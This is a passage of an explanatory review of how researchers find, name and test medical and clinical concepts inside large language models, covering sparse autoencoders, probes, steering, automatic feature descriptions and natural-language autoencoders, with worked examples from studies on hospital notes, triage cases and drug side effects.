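# Medical and clinical concepts in the internal features of large language models

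## What does it mean for a language model to have a medical feature?

A medical feature is a recurring pattern in the internal activity of a large language model that appears when a text concerns something medical, such as a disease, a drug, a hospital note or a question about a symptom. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turn text into long lists of numbers that are almost impossible for people to interpret directly. Interpretability research tries to break these lists into parts that people can name and test. To show why this is useful in practice, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recommends an unsafe drug in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Examining the model's internal activity might show whether the patient's allergy, though stated in the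 prompt, had no influence on the answer, or whether a misleading association from the training data produced it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the word "feature" hard to define and considered three working definitions. One was any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Studies of medical features mostly use a narrower sense, in which a feature is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the language model's internal activity. Such a unit may not match any concept the language model uses. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the units "latents" to distinguish them from those concepts.

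### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, partly with information from earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with about four billion parameters, has 34 layers and represents each token with 2,560 numbers. Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

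In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an output from the activation it receives and adds that output to the activation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, which is why most studies of medical features examine it.

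Because these models process text from left to right, the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it. The activation at "MI" in a hospital note can therefore carry information about the hospital setting as well as the disease. A study of whole documents also has to summarise thousands of activations. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) averaged the activations over all tokens of each hospital note, which favours whatever is present throughout the note. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used short patient cases and mostly kept each feature's highest value, which can come from a single word.

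### Why single neurons mix several concepts

Elhage and colleagues observe that a single number in a large language model's activation seems rarely to stand for just one concept, such as diabetes or asthma. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

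The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many numbers), and the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by letting their directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of available directions grows exponentially with n if small overlaps are allowed.

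Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features with overlapping directions interfere little with each other if they rarely occur together. Most medical concepts are rare in this sense; for example, very little of a general model's training text is about pancreatitis.

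Overlapping feature directions interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for "heart disease" and "hospital note" have length one and a dot product of 0.1, and an activation contains 6 units of the first and 3 of the second. Measuring the activation along the heart-disease direction then gives 6 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.3 instead of the true amount, 6. With thousands of overlapping directions, such errors can add up unless few of the directions are active at once.

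Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Elhage and colleagues studied it in toy networks trained on synthetic data, and they thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real models. The main practical consequence of the hypothesis is that someone looking for a medical concept should search for directions rather than single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to recover the directions from enough examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. In the form that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use for medical text, it approximates an activation x as

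x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is that feature's activation strength for this token. The network's encoder computes the strengths from the activation, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero strength by its direction and adds everything up. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it has many more directions than the activation has numbers. For example, one dictionary for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

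Training pursues two aims. The rebuilt activation should lie close to the original, and few features should be active. A typical training objective adds the two costs together,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, S measures how much feature activity there is, and λ sets how heavily that activity counts. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the two aims as being in tension: a handful of features is easier for people to interpret, but it leaves out more of the original. Early versions penalised the sum of the strengths. The TopK variant, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps only the k strongest features for each token. JumpReLU, the variant of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives every feature its own learned threshold and sets it to zero below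 that, so the number of active features can differ from token to token.

This procedure makes no reference to medicine or to meaning of any kind. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and training makes such features more likely but does not guarantee them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. People or other language models assign names such as "heart failure" afterwards, by inspecting the texts on which a feature fires.

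Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in 2023, when sparse autoencoders had worked only on small language models. In 2024, researchers applied them to commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4.

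The dictionaries in both efforts also missed some of the information in the models' activations. Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token and that together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A concept missing from a dictionary may therefore still be present in the model.

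The gap may be wider for medicine than these averages suggest, because most features in a general dictionary represent patterns common in general text. O'Neill and colleagues used two Gemma 2 models to train dictionaries exclusively on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained up to 20% more of the variation than general ones and included features for concepts as specific as "infectious mononucleosis". However, most of the texts were exam questions, which differ considerably from hospital records.

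### An invented example

Take two short texts, with numbers invented for the purpose. The first, "admitted with acute MI", uses the clinical abbreviation for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. The second is "my dad had a heart attack". A dictionary might decompose their activations like this:

- "admitted with acute MI" ≈ b + 6 × heart disease + 3 × hospital note
- "my dad had a heart attack" ≈ b + 5 × heart disease + 4 × family talk

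In this picture, the model stores content separately from register, the style of language that belongs to a speaker and a setting. The strength of the heart-disease feature would reveal the topic of both texts, however differently they are worded. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves 1 unit of heart disease, 3 of hospital note and −4 of family talk, so almost all of the difference is register. A researcher who compared only these two texts could mistake this mostly stylistic difference for clinical knowledge.

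A different dictionary could rebuild the same activations without a shared heart-disease feature. If the three directions are at right angles, 6 units of one and 3 of another add up to a vector about 6.7 units long, which could instead be 6.7 units of a single feature for "heart attack in a hospital note". The second text could likewise be 6.4 units of a feature for "a relative's heart attack". This dictionary would be just as accurate and would use one active feature per text instead of two, so training that rewards using few features may produce it instead. The formula fits both dictionaries, so finding out which one better describes a real model requires tests on texts that vary the condition and the wording separately.

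### Probes, directions and steering

If researchers have labelled examples, they can also look for a concept without a dictionary by training a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label such as "this note concerns heart disease" from activations. It can weight every number in the activation freely.

The difference-of-means direction is cruder. It is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average activation of texts without it:

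v = mean(x | concept present) − mean(x | concept absent)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine this with a dictionary. They average the feature strengths separately inside and outside a disease group, subtract one average from the other, and pass the difference through the decoder to get a direction in the model's own coordinates. This direction equals the difference of means between reconstructed activations, so it omits whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

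Most studies report the AUC (area under the curve) to show how well a probe, direction or feature detects a concept. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If a heart-disease score has an AUC of 0.9, a random cardiac note will score higher than a random non-cardiac note nine times out of ten. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUC is not tied to a particular cut-off, so a high value does not by itself provide a usable threshold for raising an alarm.

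Steering intervenes in the model while it runs. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, write the usual form as

h′ = h + α d

where h is the current activation, d the direction of a feature, and α the strength of the push. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In one of their demonstrations, a model that had received an English prompt began to mix Chinese into its answer, and suppressing a strongly active Chinese-language feature stopped this. No weight of the model changes in the process.

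### Readable, carried by a feature, used

These tools support claims of different strength, which discussions of medical features often run together.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations. That information may lie in a combination of activations that doesn't affect the model's answers, or the probe may be relying on something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the length of a note. A high AUC on hospital records doesn't rule out either possibility.

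Saying that a particular named feature carries the information is a stronger claim. The feature should be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent, even on texts that otherwise resemble the positive examples. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity and treat it as separate from influence on behaviour, which they tested by changing the feature's strength and observing the output.

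Claiming that the model uses the information is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention. A common choice is steering, with random directions of the same size as a comparison, since any large push can disturb a model. Even a clean steering result shows only that the output responds to a push along the direction, and the undisturbed model might reach its answers another way. Removing the concept and checking whether the answers get worse tests this more directly, though complete removal is hard when the same information is represented in several places.

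The medical studies contain examples where one of these claims holds and another does not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could tell from the activations over a patient's story whether the case was an emergency, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. But the medical features they had identified were inactive at the token where the model was about to choose its multiple-choice answer. They followed only three such features per layer, so other medical information may well have been present at that point. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read disease groups from the activations about equally well at nearly all depths of the models, but pushing along the corresponding directions changed the answers far more at some layers than at others.

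### The medical texts and labels

Medicine suits this research because professionals have already sorted a great deal of medical text by subject. Hospitals record diagnoses using a standard list of codes, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). After a patient's stay, a trained coder reads the documentation and assigns the codes that describe it. The thousands of specific codes are grouped into broad chapters, most of which cover an organ system, such as the circulatory or respiratory system. The grouping is not always what a patient would expect. For example, gout, a disease of painful joints, belongs to the endocrine and metabolic chapter.

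The notes come mainly from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that researchers can use after completing training and signing a data agreement. Its discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves, describe the whole stay. Vaidyanathan and colleagues drew 8,617 of them and labelled each with one of 17 chapters from ICD-9, an older edition of the classification. They used only the primary code because the longer lists often contain entries that staff copied from earlier visits or added for billing. The labels are therefore expert judgments made for an administrative purpose. The summaries also include the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the text a model processes often names the disease.

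The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, links terms from many medical vocabularies and gives those with the same meaning a single identifier. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, share one. The UMLS also sorts concepts into types such as diseases, drugs and symptoms. Researchers can use it to test whether a feature responds to a concept under its different names.

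Triage vignettes are short patient cases for which the model must say how urgently care is needed. The set from Fraile Navarro and colleagues has 60 cases and four possible answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within a few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Each case is written both as a structured summary and as a conversational description of symptoms. Half of the cases have two acceptable answers, which reflects real disagreement about urgency but makes right and wrong responses harder to distinguish. Sixty cases is also a small sample for estimating an AUC precisely.

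### The open dictionaries

Training a dictionary for every layer of a model is expensive, so most medical studies use one that a large company has released. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the first of the three main suites in August 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the next generation of Google's open models. The Qwen Team released dictionaries for Alibaba's models in May 2026.

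| Suite | Models covered | Base or chat versions | Features per dictionary | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B at all layers, 27B at three layers | Base, plus some layers of the 9B chat model | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Both | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) | about 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, 50 or 100 active |

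A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat version is trained further to follow instructions. Each dictionary belongs to one layer of one model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied the Qwen3-8B dictionary, which comes from the base model, to the chat version. They reported a rebuilding error of about 34%, against about 14% for two Gemma chat models. The mismatch between dictionary and model may explain part of that gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since added dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

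A narrow disease is also less likely to have its own feature in a small dictionary. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features to most users who want to find or steer particular traits, but both Vaidyanathan and colleagues and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the smallest size, 16,384, for their Gemma models. The same announcement says the team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although the team still expects the tools to be useful to others.

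Reliance on released dictionaries also determines which models researchers study for medical features. Almost all of the evidence comes from open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Results from these smaller models may not hold for the leading commercial systems, which most patients and doctors consult, and outside researchers cannot record those systems' activations.

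## How do researchers find and name medical features?

The features a sparse autoencoder learns have index numbers but no names. One of the 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 3 12B may respond to chest pain, but researchers have to find it. Many start with texts they have already sorted. They look for features that fire on medical texts and rarely on others, or train a classifier to find the features that predict a medical label. Others start with a single feature and ask a language model to describe the texts on which that feature fires. Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation directly into English without using a dictionary.

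### Contrasting medical and non-medical prompts

The contrast method takes two sets of prompts, one medical and one not, and returns a short list of features. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used it to choose the medical features in their triage study. For each prompt they recorded a feature's peak activation, which is its highest strength on any token, and then computed

score = mean peak on medical prompts − mean peak on non-medical prompts

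They dropped every feature that fired on fewer than 70% of the medical prompts or on more than 10% of the non-medical ones. They then kept the three highest-scoring remaining features in each layer.

For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, the medical set consisted of the 60 triage cases in their conversational version, and the non-medical set of 30 prompts that the researchers wrote by hand. A feature therefore had to fire on at least 42 medical prompts and at most 3 of the others. The following counts are invented:

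| Invented feature | Fires on medical prompts | Fires on non-medical prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily symptoms | 48 of 60 (80%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | Passes |
| Worried request for advice | 58 of 60 (97%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | Fails, fires too often outside medicine |
| Pancreatitis | 1 of 60 (2%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | Fails, fires on too few medical prompts |

The pancreatitis feature may be the most precise of the three, but the rule rejects it by design. Dropping the 70% requirement would hardly help, because a peak of 30 on a single case adds only 0.5 to the average over 60 cases. The rule can therefore find only features for medicine as a whole, and the dictionary may contain features for specific diseases that the rule misses. With finer labels, the same subtraction can find narrower concepts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, used ICD codes to build a direction for each disease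 chapter.

The choice of non-medical prompts matters as much as the thresholds. In each of the 30 controls, as in the triage cases, a person describes a concern and asks for guidance, but the topic is an everyday one such as feeding a new puppy or keeping a sourdough starter. A feature for first-person requests therefore fires on both sets and fails the 10% limit. If the controls had been news articles, that feature would have separated the two sets and been mistaken for a medical one.

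The controls are only a partial match. Most are about hobbies, pets or plans, and few express any alarm, so a general distress feature could still pass. There are also only 30 controls, so a feature that fires on 15% of such everyday messages would have about a one in three chance of firing on 3 or fewer of them.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues admit another weakness: they selected the features on the same 60 cases they later used to study them. Features chosen because they fire strongly on these cases will probably look more dependable there than on new ones. The researchers note that selecting features on a separate set of prompts would support firmer conclusions.

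The features for Gemma 3 4B came from an earlier, more independent selection that used English, Spanish and French exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The medical questions covered subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, and the non-medical ones covered philosophy, world religions and global facts. Comparing across three languages should exclude features that respond only to English medical words. The researchers also confirmed that the chosen features activate on free-form medical text, and that removing them lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions in all three languages but not on non-medical questions.

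These three features fired in 30, 44 and 26 of the 60 triage cases. Only the second would have met the 70% requirement that the researchers applied to the other two models. Part of the gap may come from the difference between exam questions and patients' messages. But it also suggests that firing rates in the larger models are high partly because the researchers selected features that fired often.

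The result also depends on the layer. In the earlier layers the researchers examined in Gemma 3 12B, the contrast mostly selected features tied to medical vocabulary, which also responded to the wording of the answer options. In the later layers, the selected features were most active inside the patient's story in at least 98% of cases.

### Training a classifier on the features

With labelled examples, researchers can train a classifier on all the features at once and see which ones it gives weight to. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether the activations for a drug's name reveal the drug's side effects. Each of its 399 examples pairs a drug with one of four conditions: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack or gastrointestinal bleeding. For 165 pairs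 there is established evidence that the drug causes the condition, and for the other 234 there is none.

The researchers ran the drug names through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the activations with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. For each condition, they trained a logistic regression on each feature's highest value over the tokens of the name. A penalty on the weights set most of them to zero, which left a short list of features per condition.

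Using features from layer 9, the classifier had an AUC of 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for bleeding. Asking the model directly whether the drug causes the condition gave significantly worse results for every condition except liver injury. This comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled pairs, while the model was given no examples and a prompt that the researchers had not optimised.

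The features on the list were harder to interpret. In a brief manual check, only 46.6% were even loosely related to science. One feature in the kidney-injury classifier was described as "references to footwear or ankle attributes". Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that it reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation, which matter for kidney health. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because with about 100 drugs per condition and 131,072 features to choose from, some unrelated features will correlate with the labels. The researchers tested each classifier on drugs it had not been trained on, which supports its predictions as a whole but not the meaning of any single feature.

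Even the predictions have more than one possible explanation. Ibuprofen and ketoprofen share a name ending and a tendency to cause stomach bleeding. A classifier that had seen one of them in training could classify the other correctly by recognising the drug family, without any stored knowledge about that drug.

An older study, *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), examined an encoder of 110 million parameters that already assigned ICD codes to hospital notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. An encoder processes text in both directions and classifies it instead of continuing it. The usual way to explain its predictions was to highlight the words that received the most attention weight for a code, but these were often uninformative, such as "and" for a code for postoperative wound infection.

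The researchers' method, AutoCodeDL, uses dictionaries of 6,144 features, which they trained on the encoder's activations for 38,427 notes. To connect a feature with codes, they subtracted its contribution from a token's activation,

x̃ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

and recorded which codes lost the most probability. In the wound example, the activation at "and" contained a feature for failed wound healing. The encoder had presumably carried that information over from the surrounding words.

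To test this more widely, Wu and colleagues took 12,891 highlighted stop words, which are common words such as "and". For 91% of them, the code the word had been highlighted for was among the ten codes most closely linked to the word's strongest features. With a dictionary of random directions, the figure was 37%.

People found the same features much harder to recognise. A physician and a medical trainee looked at sets of five text snippets, four that strongly activated a feature and one chosen at random, and tried to spot the random one. They spotted it for 49% of the features in one type of sparse autoencoder and 56% in another. Guessing would give 20%, but they also scored 44% on random directions. A feature can evidently be closely tied to a model's output without having a theme that a physician can name.

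Wu and colleagues also suspected that their features were broader than ICD codes, because strongly amplifying 1,353 of the features switched on 3,681 different codes. This is weak evidence, since amplifying random directions switched on just as many.

### Plain probes against features

In the drug study, classifiers trained on features did about as well as small neural networks trained on the raw activations, so decomposing the activations into features did not improve accuracy or reduce it much.

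The same pattern appears well beyond medicine. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, much as in the contrast method, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

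The researchers then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When feature-based probes were among the options, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than without them. The features did not help when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong, although ready-made concepts should be most useful in these conditions.

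They were also less robust when the texts changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase. If researchers select a medical feature using only English text, it could have the same defect.

How often feature-based probes beat plain probes depends heavily on how much of the text each can use. Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature-based probes won on 2.2% of tasks when both kinds used only the last token of each text. The share rose to 19.6% when the feature-based probes used each feature's highest value over the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also draw on all tokens. The medical studies by Berkowitz and colleagues and by Fraile Navarro and colleagues both use peak values over many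 tokens, so a probe limited to one token would be too weak a comparison for them.

Such differences may also explain why some studies report an advantage for features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with a more favourable one by Gallifant and colleagues. The studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features they select and what baseline they use, so the survey concludes that their results need not contradict each other.

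Newer evidence mostly supports the case for plain probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, because there is no list of the concepts a real model contains. Plain probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88, even though the features were known to exist as directions in the activations.

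*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normally trained dictionaries with ones whose directions were random and stayed fixed during training. The trained dictionaries captured about 81% of the variation in the activations, against 27% for the random ones. But the best single feature from a trained dictionary scored 0.77 on classification tasks, against 0.71 for the best from a random one. With thousands of candidates, finding one feature that separates two sets of texts fairly well is weak evidence that the dictionary has learned the concept. A study that reports a medical feature should therefore run the same search on random directions.

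In return, features show the parts that make up a prediction. A plain probe for kidney injury outputs one number per drug, whereas the list of features in the drug study revealed the odd footwear feature. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's. One feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop.

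The researchers could have discovered this without a dictionary of features, because their plain probe also responded to punctuation when they ran it over a large collection of other text. They still see a practical advantage in features, because public platforms already offer tools for describing them, and a theoretical one, because a task can be split into several separate features. Finding features also does not require labels in advance, so researchers can come across concepts that nobody thought to probe for.

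### Naming a feature automatically

A dictionary has far too many features for people to inspect one by one, so researchers let language models write the descriptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on 50,000 short fragments of web text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activation and show five of them, with the token values, to GPT-4, which writes a description.
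3. Give the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, and let it predict the token values for five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual values. This is the description's score.

Many newer studies use a simpler test called detection. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, a judge model receives the feature's description and a set of new texts, then predicts whether the feature fires on each text. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the description is "chest pain" and the judge is right about 18 of 20 texts, the score is 0.9.

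O'Neill and colleagues applied this approach to their medical dictionaries. They drew examples from every level of activation, because a description based only on the strongest cases can be too narrow. They also showed the model writing the descriptions which output words each feature makes more likely. Besides detection, they measured whether using a description as a search query retrieves the texts on which the feature fires. This process produced names such as "infectious mononucleosis".

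A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature fires on the test texts, but not that the feature represents what the description names. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the test cannot distinguish what a feature captures from something that merely occurs alongside it. Suppose a feature responds to furosemide, a drug that doctors often prescribe for heart failure. If most of the test texts that mention the drug are about heart failure, the description "heart failure" will score well but then fail on a text about a patient who takes the drug for another reason.

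The description may also fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found about 100 features in its data that were all labeled "plural nouns". Detection measures only whether the description predicts when one feature fires, so all 100 can score high even though the label doesn't distinguish them. If a medical dictionary had dozens of features labeled "medical terminology", a researcher could not tell from the label which one to study.

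A feature may not fire on text that matches its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new passages to fit each description and checked whether the feature fired. Eight features had a naming score above 0.9 but never fired on the new passages, though for three of them this may be because of how the passages began. Low scores can also mislead, since the study shows features with scores of 0.6 or less that look easy to interpret and fire reliably.

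The choice of test texts can inflate a score. The judge often has to decide whether marked words fit the description, and the texts and marked words chosen can reveal the answer without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proposes that a score should count as evidence only if the judge scores higher than every simple rule that ignores the description. The paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

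Near misses make the test stricter. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which stays low if either is low. Suppose a feature labelled "heart attack" fires on 9 of 10 descriptions of heart attacks but stays inactive on only 4 of 10 descriptions of panic attacks or heartburn. Its score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.55. Without the near misses, the label might have looked almost perfect. Such tests are particularly important in medicine because different conditions share many symptoms and words.

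Researchers can detect some naming errors only by checking how the feature behaves on labelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The footwear feature in the drug study could also be mislabelled, since Berkowitz and colleagues took their descriptions from a public website.

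*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. The method inserts the direction into the model's own activations. The description still has to be tested against the texts on which the feature fires.

### Putting an activation into words without a dictionary

If a language model can describe a feature's direction, it can also attempt to describe a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the error of the round trip,

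‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The result is a few short paragraphs of English for each activation, with no fixed list of features behind them.

Training from scratch was unstable, and the verbalizer at first wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this step, the reconstructions captured about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to better reconstructions, which raised the figure to 60 to 80% in three Claude models. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style kept the texts readable.

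The training objective does not reward true statements, and the texts contain many false ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were correct more often than specific details, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Statements repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

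Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied a released version for Gemma 3 12B to their triage prompts, and one of their examples shows the same weakness. In a prompt without answer options, the text for the end of the patient's message correctly described a medical question from a patient. In the multiple-choice prompt for the same case, the text for one option's letter described a list of choices for "a moral/ethical dilemma", although the options were about how soon to see a doctor.

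Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the training criterion. Text can contain enough information for the reconstructor to recover the activation without describing it correctly. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "heart failure" for every note about a breathless patient, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words back into the matching activation, the reconstruction would be good even for patients with pneumonia.

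Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two copies do not seem to rely on odd phrasing. But a paraphrase would also preserve a consistently wrong diagnosis, so this check would not detect one.

Interventions provide a more independent check. In one experiment, the text for an activation in the middle of a rhyming couplet suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then completed the rhyme in line with the edit about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the activation to the output, but note that the results don't establish what the activation represents.

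Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the verbalizer's descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method. It also warns that the method takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Describing a 2,000-token discharge summary would take several hundred thousand tokens, and each autoencoder covers only one layer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is an early attempt to reduce factual errors in the descriptions, tested on activations from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

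The method is appealing for medicine because the verbalizer could in principle name a rare disease for which a dictionary has no feature. But disease names are the kind of specific detail that these texts most often get wrong. If the patient's note mentions the disease, a researcher can check the name against it. If the text mentions suspected sepsis and the note never uses the word, the researcher cannot tell from the note whether the model represents that suspicion or the verbalizer invented it.

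## Do the features respond to a patient's condition or to medical words?

A feature that fires on the hospital records of heart-attack patients might respond to the heart attack itself or to words common in such records, such as "troponin", "stent" and "aspirin". Both kinds of feature would have a high AUC, and both might get the automatic description "heart attack". They behave differently only on records where the words don't match the patient's condition, such as that of a pneumonia patient whose father had a heart attack.

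Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied eleven models and concluded that the features they found respond to the clinical situation in a note rather than to its vocabulary. Their results show that the features distinguish between groups of diseases and that neither the length nor the style of the notes explains this, but they do not rule out vocabulary as the explanation.

### Building a direction for each disease chapter

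The researchers built a set of 8,617 discharge summaries, taking at most 1,000 per ICD chapter so that common conditions would not dominate. The circulatory and respiratory chapters reached that limit, while congenital anomalies had only 78 notes. The researchers split the notes by patient into two halves, using the first to choose features, layers and directions and the second to compute the results. A feature that suited the first half by luck would therefore lose its advantage in the second. For models of 27 billion parameters and above, they used a smaller set of 4,334 notes.

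Five of the models belong to the Qwen family: three base models, one chat model and II-Medical-8B, which had extra medical training. The other six are Gemma 3 models with 4 or 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, a chat version and a medical version called MedGemma.

The researchers used the dictionary to turn each note's average activation into a list of feature strengths, z. The direction for a chapter C is

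v_C = W_dec (mean of z over notes in C − mean of z over all other notes)

where W_dec is the decoder, the matrix that holds the direction of every feature. Take three invented features and the circulatory chapter:

| Invented feature | Mean strength in circulatory notes | Mean strength in other notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Diuretic drugs | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Discharge instructions | 6 | 6 | 0 |

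The chapter direction is then 4 × chest pain + 2 × diuretic drugs. The feature for discharge instructions is the strongest of the three, but it cancels out because it is equally strong in both groups. The subtraction removes whatever all discharge summaries share, including most of their style, but keeps any differences between the groups, including drug names.

To score a new note, the researchers measured how far its average activation h points along the direction:

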